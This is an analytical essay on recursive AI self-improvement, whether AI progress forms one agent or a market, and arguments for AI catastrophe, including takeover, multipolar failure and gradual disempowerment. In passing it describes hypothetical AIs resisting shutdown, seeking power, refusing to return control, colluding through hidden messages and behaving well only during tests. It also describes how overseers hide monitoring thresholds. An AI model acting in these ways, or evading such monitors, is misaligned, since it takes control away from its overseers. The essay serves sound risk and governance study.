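The bottleneck objection is therefore stronger against infinite growth than against very rapid growth. Even a steady tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent sceptics, argues that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive improvement could soon change AI's abilities in ways that matter for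 safety.

This intermediate position is the most convincing because it doesn't require improvement to continue without limit. It gives less support to the idea of a single dominant mind because, as Thorstad notes, slower growth leaves more time for rivals to compete and for people to react.

### What the "self" refers to

Genewein and colleagues use the "self" in self-improvement in a purely structural sense. A process improves itself if its results feed back into it, whether or not any individual lasts from one round to the next. They describe three ways this can happen:

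- Through code: AI produces better training methods, chip designs or program code for the next generation.
- Through data: AI produces proofs, software tools and worked solutions that later systems can learn from or look up. The game-playing program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by learning from games against itself, while its basic design stayed the same.
- Through division of labour: specialisation saves resources, which a group of AI systems can use to support more members and more specialists.

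A system that writes better code may produce a successor that replaces it. A useful proof can help any system that reads it, including a rival company's. Division of labour can improve a group of systems even if every member stays the same.

A final goal could hinder self-improvement. Because of goal-content integrity, an AI that wanted to minimise disease would have reason not to build a smarter successor unless it could check that the successor had the same goal. A market of services without lasting goals would not face this obstacle. However, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all later systems. A line of successors might then share one goal, but only because an earlier system already had that goal and could pass it on.

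Any loop of this kind also needs a test of whether a change is an improvement. AlphaZero's wins provided one. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would change its own code only after proving the change worthwhile, but it would need complete information about itself, and there are limits to what any such system can prove. Genewein and colleagues say nobody yet has a test of general ability that works beyond the human level and can keep pace with rapid improvement. Without one, the process could stall or make systems worse.

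The choice of test would also influence the goals of later systems. If a company kept only the versions that sold best, its AI could become better at selling itself even though no human or machine chose that goal.

### AI's share in AI research

Companies already use AI for part of the work of developing AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the second-highest level, at which AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work that Anthropic measured had reached the highest level, at which AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution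 and put it into use without human involvement.

The figure is rough. Anthropic derived it from Slack messages and other internal records, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

AI can do a large share of the work without producing a large gain in speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster by August, but that the company did not yet believe the pace had doubled. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck there, as Thorstad's argument would predict.

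Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes between carrying out a task that someone else specified, designing an approach to a given goal, and deciding which problems are worth working on. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company adopted in May 2026, but a system could write all of the code without choosing which problems to work on.

### Why the process need not become one mind

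In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Suppose some of them test ways to filter training data. Staff choose the most promising method and approve a training run, which uses chips that another company designed with the help of a different model. Customers then complain about the new model, and their complaints affect how Anthropic trains the next one. The process as a whole improves itself, but no participant does every part, and the participants have different aims.

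The process might still count as one agent under Jørgensen and colleagues' prediction test if a single goal explained how it responded to change. The company's goal of staying ahead of its competitors might explain much of what happens. But that goal would belong to an organisation of people and machines, and the chip designer would have goals of its own. Two rival companies can speed up each other's progress by publishing research without becoming one decision-maker.

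The process would come closer to the unified-agent view if one system chose the problems, did the research, judged the results and passed its own final goal to each successor. Anthropic's figures show rapid progress in doing the research, but they are not evidence that Claude has a final goal to pass on.

### Order without a controller

Ants can find a short route to food without any ant planning it or comparing the alternatives. Each ant leaves a scent and tends to follow the strongest trail. Ants on a short route return sooner, so scent builds up faster there and attracts more ants.

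Order of this kind doesn't require a goal, as the sand dune shows, so some biologists and philosophers look for something more than order to explain goals. In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis", or self-production, for systems such as living cells that continually make their own parts. Varela argued that self-production gives a system a point of view from which things matter, as sugar matters to a bacterium that needs it as food. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo added that a system must also detect and correct threats to its survival, because otherwise it would only be alive or dead, and nothing could go better or worse for it.

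In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) argues that things matter to an organism because its survival depends on its surroundings, and that nothing matters in this way to a machine. He concludes that a tool has only the intelligence and purposes of the people who make or use it. Even a self-repairing robot would differ from an animal, because an animal's cells also maintain themselves.

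Bruiger thinks AI may not remain a tool, because the attempt to automate everything leads towards artificial organisms. These would have their own goals, which might conflict with their programmers' goals. He agrees with defenders of the unified-agent view that autonomous AI could escape control, but he expects its goals to come from self-maintenance rather than from training for difficult tasks.

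### Whether a trained goal can work the same way

Defenders of the unified-agent view can reply that a trained goal would have many of the same effects as a self-organised one. Suppose training leaves an AI with a lasting aim of reducing disease. It continues to pursue this aim after its operators assign it to bridge design, finds ways around obstacles and protects its power supply. The AI maintains itself in order to reduce disease, whereas a bacterium's goal of finding sugar comes from its need to maintain itself. An AI with either kind of goal would resist being switched off. An assigned goal can have the same effects while the assignment lasts, since an AI that has to run a vaccine factory for a year must keep the factory supplied with electricity.

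Self-maintenance also seems too narrow a basis for goals. A hunger striker may risk death for a political cause, and the cause is still her own. Her ability to care about it may depend on having a living body, but the goal's content does not come from staying alive. A goal can also come from outside and still be one's own. Farmers bred sheepdogs to herd sheep, yet a sheepdog may try to herd children when no farmer is present.

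The autopoietic view may still be right that nothing can go well or badly for an AI with a trained goal. That would matter for whether people owe it anything, but not for predicting what it will do. Prediction depends mainly on whether the goal persists, and a goal could persist in a system that doesn't produce its own parts.

### What maintains an AI

If having goals requires self-maintenance, a single AI model is a poor candidate, because it depends on the company that runs it to buy electricity, replace broken chips and train a successor. The company can survive the loss of any one model or employee, so by this standard it is more likely than the model to have goals of its own.

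A market of AI services might also count as self-organising. Services that earned enough could pay for their computers, and new ones could replace those that failed. After 20 years, the market might still be designing vaccines even if none of the original services remained. If the services also built the chips and power stations they needed, the market would be close to producing itself. It would have no central controller, and its members could still compete for the same contracts.

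A system without a controller can also be unified. No neuron controls a brain, yet a brain usually belongs to one person with fairly coherent plans. Varela described an organism as a "meshwork of selfless selves", a whole that acts coherently although none of its parts directs the rest. An AI made of many services could become unified in the same way if the services came to share information and act on common goals. It could also remain like a market, in which prices coordinate buyers and sellers who want different things.

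## Which arguments about catastrophe depend on unity and agency

Some arguments for catastrophe assume a single agent. Others don't, so they could apply even if a market of AI services never grew into one. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) analyse an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Neither premise specifies how many systems there will be or whether they will have goals. Unity and agency become relevant when someone has to explain why powerful AI would be so destructive.

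### The standard argument, premise by premise

In his 2014 book, Bostrom attributes catastrophe to an agent that nobody can stop. Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* reconstructs the argument from four premises.

| Premise | Needs one agent? | Needs goals of its own? |
|---|---|---|
| People will probably develop superintelligence | No | No |
| Some superintelligent agent will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage | Yes | Yes, or it has no reason to use its lead |
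| It will probably take most of the resources in the accessible universe for its own purposes | Yes | Yes |
| Those purposes will probably conflict with human values | No | Yes |

This version of the argument requires both unity and agency. Several equally powerful systems could block one another, and a system without goals would have no use for the universe's resources.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a version of the argument that depends much less on unity. He considers AI systems that plan to achieve objectives, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. He first put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

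| Premise | Needs one agent? | Needs goals of its own? |
|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build such systems | No | No, assigned goals are enough |
| People will have strong incentives to build them | No | No, assigned goals are enough |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive | No | Not necessarily, since a badly specified assignment could cause this |
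| Some systems in use will seek power and together do, say, more than $1 trillion of damage | No | Not necessarily, for the same reason |
| Their power-seeking will permanently disempower nearly everyone | No, the effects can add up | Probably, since the goals have to last |
| This will be an existential catastrophe | No | No |

Goals matter to Carlsmith because they make a mistake hard to correct. A power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is difficult to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

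An assigned goal could have the same effect. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which someone asks a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to test its drugs. The system's only goal is the one it was assigned, which it has taken too literally.

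Thorstad doubts that real systems would go this far. Power may help with almost any goal, but it does not follow that most agents will seek it, let alone seek enough to disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Minor misalignment is not enough for catastrophe either, since a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. When he put Russell's example to GPT-4o, it refused to give anyone tumours and explained that the point of curing cancer was to save lives.

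The refusal shows that the model understands the assignment better than Russell's imaginary system does. The refusal is weaker evidence of how a model would act, because Zhou and Ackerman found that models' stated preferences did not reliably affect their work. But Thorstad is right that existing examples of misalignment fall far short of what the argument requires.

His objection is weaker if there are many systems. Suppose 10,000 AI systems each manage a ten-thousandth of the world economy, and each refuses to hand back its part. People would have lost control of the whole economy, although no system had tried to dominate the world. Each system would still have to value keeping its share above the wishes of the people who wanted it back, but this is a much smaller fault than wanting total power.

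### Competition with nobody in charge

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a catastrophe that no single agent causes. "Multipolar" means that there are several powerful parties. In his main story, technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Businesses that use it make decisions faster, so their competitors have to adopt it too. The automated businesses trade more and more with each other, in materials, construction, utilities and robots, until they need no outside suppliers.

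People receive cheap goods throughout, which makes it hard to prove in court that anyone has harmed them. By the time they realise the businesses no longer serve them, they are too dependent on the businesses to shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

Critch then changes the details. Engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate instead of losing their business to digital currencies, but the story ends the same way. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than diverting one member. Similarly, shutting down one AI company would do little if competition pushed another to take its place. He prefers not to call the process itself an agent.

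In another of his stories, two countries set their detection systems to retaliate automatically against any attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Neither system wants power, and each is carrying out its government's policy.

The business story leaves unclear why an AI that faithfully served a company's shareholders would let them run out of oxygen. One possibility is that the AI has acquired different goals, in which case the story depends on agency after all. The other is that every company wants to slow down but none dares to go first.

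How much a company would lose by being the first to spend money on protecting people depends on how fast its rivals grow. Suppose two companies start out the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends a little on protecting people and grows by 9 per cent. After 50 years, the first company is about 1.6 times as large as the second. But if AI raises their growth rates to 100 and 90 per cent, it is 13 times as large after the same period. Competition is therefore a much greater danger in a very fast-growing economy, unless governments make every company bear the same cost.

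### Conflict, collusion and adaptation

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get a worse result than they could have, as the two vaccine factories did when both kept using the old vials. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete, as when copies of one model keep the price of a vaccine high.

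None of these requires an agent with goals of its own. If two hostile countries each have a perfectly obedient AI, the AIs may fight because their governments would. Making each AI do what its owner wants is therefore not enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Small errors can also add up. If 100 services work in sequence, each is right 99 per cent of the time and nobody checks the results, the whole chain will be right only about 37 per cent of the time. Hammond and colleagues also list "emergent agency" as a risk factor, meaning that harmless systems may combine into a group with new abilities or goals. This risk is the closest to the unified-agent view, but the single agent would appear only after people had deployed the parts.

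*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual way of developing AI makes such failures more likely. Developers train a model on fixed text, improve it against a fixed reward model and test it on fixed benchmarks. Unlike people, institutions and other AI systems, these don't change in response to what the model does.

Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing booking systems have learned to make phantom reservations so that their own users will always get a table. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and prices rise with the apparent demand. Although every system has done its job, hundreds of people cannot eat out while fully booked restaurants have empty tables. Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of optimisation self-undermining, because the more aggressively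 a system exploits a pattern, the sooner others change their behaviour and the pattern disappears.

A superintelligence might be able to predict these reactions. One reply is that it would have no data on a world that already contained it, that people would react to its predictions, and that nobody could model so many participants at once. On this view, even correct predictions would not entitle a system to impose an outcome on people who had no chance to contest it.

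The reply about prediction is only partly convincing, because a system that keeps learning after release does not need to foresee everything. Developers can also train AI against opponents that adapt, as they did when AlphaZero played against itself. But a system that learns to win at chess does not thereby learn to cooperate, for example by sharing restaurant tables. The paper therefore gives a good reason not to assume that cooperation will come with greater ability, though it does not show that a superintelligence could not learn to cooperate. Most of its real examples, such as political polarisation and inflated prices, are harmful but not catastrophic.

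### Misuse and gradual disempowerment

Misuse requires neither unity nor agency in the AI, because a person supplies the goal. If a health agency can use a predictor to find a protein that would protect people from a virus, a terrorist might also be able to use it to find a mutation that would help the virus spread. The agency would still be at a disadvantage, because it has to make and deliver billions of doses, while the terrorist needs only one virus that works.

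A catastrophe might not require malice either. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI takeover. The process would go roughly as follows:

1. Institutions currently need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence gives people some protection even where they cannot vote.
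2. AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute. Companies and states that keep people in charge fall behind, and there is less reason to train people for jobs that AI may soon do.
3. People lose economic influence. Strikes no longer stop production, and boycotts matter less as wages, and the spending they pay for, decline.
4. States need their citizens less. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits resembles one that lives on oil revenue, and an automated police force will not refuse to fire on a crowd.
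5. Each loss makes the others worse. Companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. If the state protects people by paying them an income, it gains power over them.
6. People can no longer change course. Eventually they may not be able to afford land, energy or food.

Culture could change in a similar way. An ideology that destroyed its believers' communities used to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

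People might feel prosperous in the early stages. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to labour. Suppose people's income starts at 60 in an economy of 100. If the economy grows to 10,000 and their income to 300, they are five times richer, but their share has fallen from 60 to 3 per cent. Companies that want land for data centres could then outbid them.

Gradual loss of control does not require AI systems to conspire or have final goals. *Gradual Disempowerment* allows that it could happen even if every system follows its instructions throughout, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classifies it as unintentional and multi-agent.

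The argument requires AI to keep improving until it can replace people almost everywhere, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The comparison with oil states can also be challenged, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive a source of revenue that doesn't depend on citizens' work. But Norway still needs its people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so its example doesn't show whether democracy would survive if the state no longer needed them.

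The most extreme outcome Kulveit and colleagues imagine is an economy that devotes almost all its activity to calculations with no human purpose. This outcome is also hard to explain if the AI systems have no goals of their own, because somebody still has to pay for those calculations. The owners might, but then a few people would have kept their power while the rest lost it.

A company might keep expanding because its rules reward growth, even though none of its directors still wants it to. By Jørgensen and colleagues' prediction test, such a company could be an agent with a goal that none of its members has. Most people could lose their influence without an agent acting against human wishes, but it is harder to see how everyone could lose it without one.

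### Whether the alarm survives

Some critics think the case for alarm depends on the popular picture of superintelligence. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion opposes a proposed treaty to ban superintelligence. It attributes the fear of human extinction to the beliefs that intelligence is objectively measurable, that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and that it will develop goals independently of people. The essay describes each belief as mostly or entirely false. It still says that AI can be dangerous and that governments should test and approve the more powerful systems.

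This is a reasonable challenge to Bostrom's version of the argument, but it is much weaker against the others. Carlsmith treats intelligence as a loose cluster of abilities and puts little emphasis on recursive self-improvement. Neither Critch's accidental war nor the gradual loss of human influence requires AI to have goals of its own.

Removing the single agent does remove one reason for alarm, which is an intelligent opponent that anticipates every attempt to stop it. Competitive pressure is hard to overcome, but it doesn't plan. Governments have sometimes overcome it, as in 1987, when they agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. On the other hand, people can at least try to switch off a single system, but they can't switch off an economy.

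A 2026 paper from RAND, an American research organisation, takes nearly the opposite view to the essay, arguing that a distributed superintelligence already exists because models and agents together have abilities that no single model has. This standard is much weaker than most definitions of superintelligence, since any company whose staff can do more together than alone would also meet it.

But the paper's practical advice doesn't depend on the label. It recommends that governments look beyond a few leading laboratories to agents and open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a model from its website but cannot recall copies already downloaded.

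### One model or a whole market

If the danger is a single agent, the obvious safeguard is to test and align a model before anyone uses it, and to keep a reliable way of switching it off. Such testing can miss dangers that come from many systems, because a model that passes every test alone may still cause harm when it interacts with others. Some governments are beginning to consider this risk. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *risks and controls for multi agent systems report* (2026) covers failures in how agents interact and in how people govern them.

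Tomašev and colleagues propose a detailed system for governing a market of AI agents. It has four layers: rules for the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation through law and insurance.

In a market for vaccine design, each service would have a digital identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on a risky job, it would have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted negligently or maliciously. Services would not have unrestricted internet access, and people would approve consequential actions. If the services' transactions suddenly multiplied, automatic circuit breakers could raise fees, slow some services down or pause the whole market.

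The rules would also charge agents for harm to others. For example, an agent would pay a high fee to fill a shared database with material that was 95 per cent redundant, because this would make everyone's searches slower and less accurate. Overseers would keep some of their warning thresholds secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that such a market may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can watch transactions more easily than they can interpret a model's internal reasoning. This is plausible for payments and formal contracts but less so for conversation, since Hammond and colleagues warn that agents may collude through messages hidden in innocent-looking text. Human approval could also stop working as a safeguard if agents requested it thousands of times an hour.

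The layers protect one another only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the four catches 90 per cent of dangerous plans. If their failures are independent, one plan in 10,000 gets past them all. But if all four rely on the same AI model, and one plan in 20 can fool that model, about 500 times as many will get through.

The proposal has economic and political weaknesses too. Safety checks cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless customers will pay more for certified services. Developers could run open-weight agents outside the market. A company, government or group of agents that controlled the market's central infrastructure could turn off the safeguards or use them against others.

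Unity still affects how well the rules would work. A bond deters a service that cares about its own money, but if 1,000 apparently independent services were copies with the same final goal, one could forfeit its bond to help the rest. The proposal addresses this partly by looking for tightly connected groups of agents and limiting how much computing power any group can acquire. It also requires every agent to be aligned individually, so it supplements the testing of single models.

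| Danger | Most useful safeguards | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with a harmful goal | Testing, alignment and reliable shutdown | A model that behaves well only during tests |
| Many agents that compete or collude | Market rules, monitoring and legal liability | Agents outside the market, or secret cooperation |
| People who misuse a capable system | Limits on access and on dangerous abilities | Copies that people have already downloaded |
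| Institutions that no longer need people | Measures of human influence, and stronger human control of institutions | A decline that looks like prosperity |

A well-run agent market would do little about the last of these dangers. It could prevent fraud, collusion and sudden crashes while its agents steadily replaced human workers and managers. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output and of major corporate decisions, so that people can at least see the change happening. They also say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.
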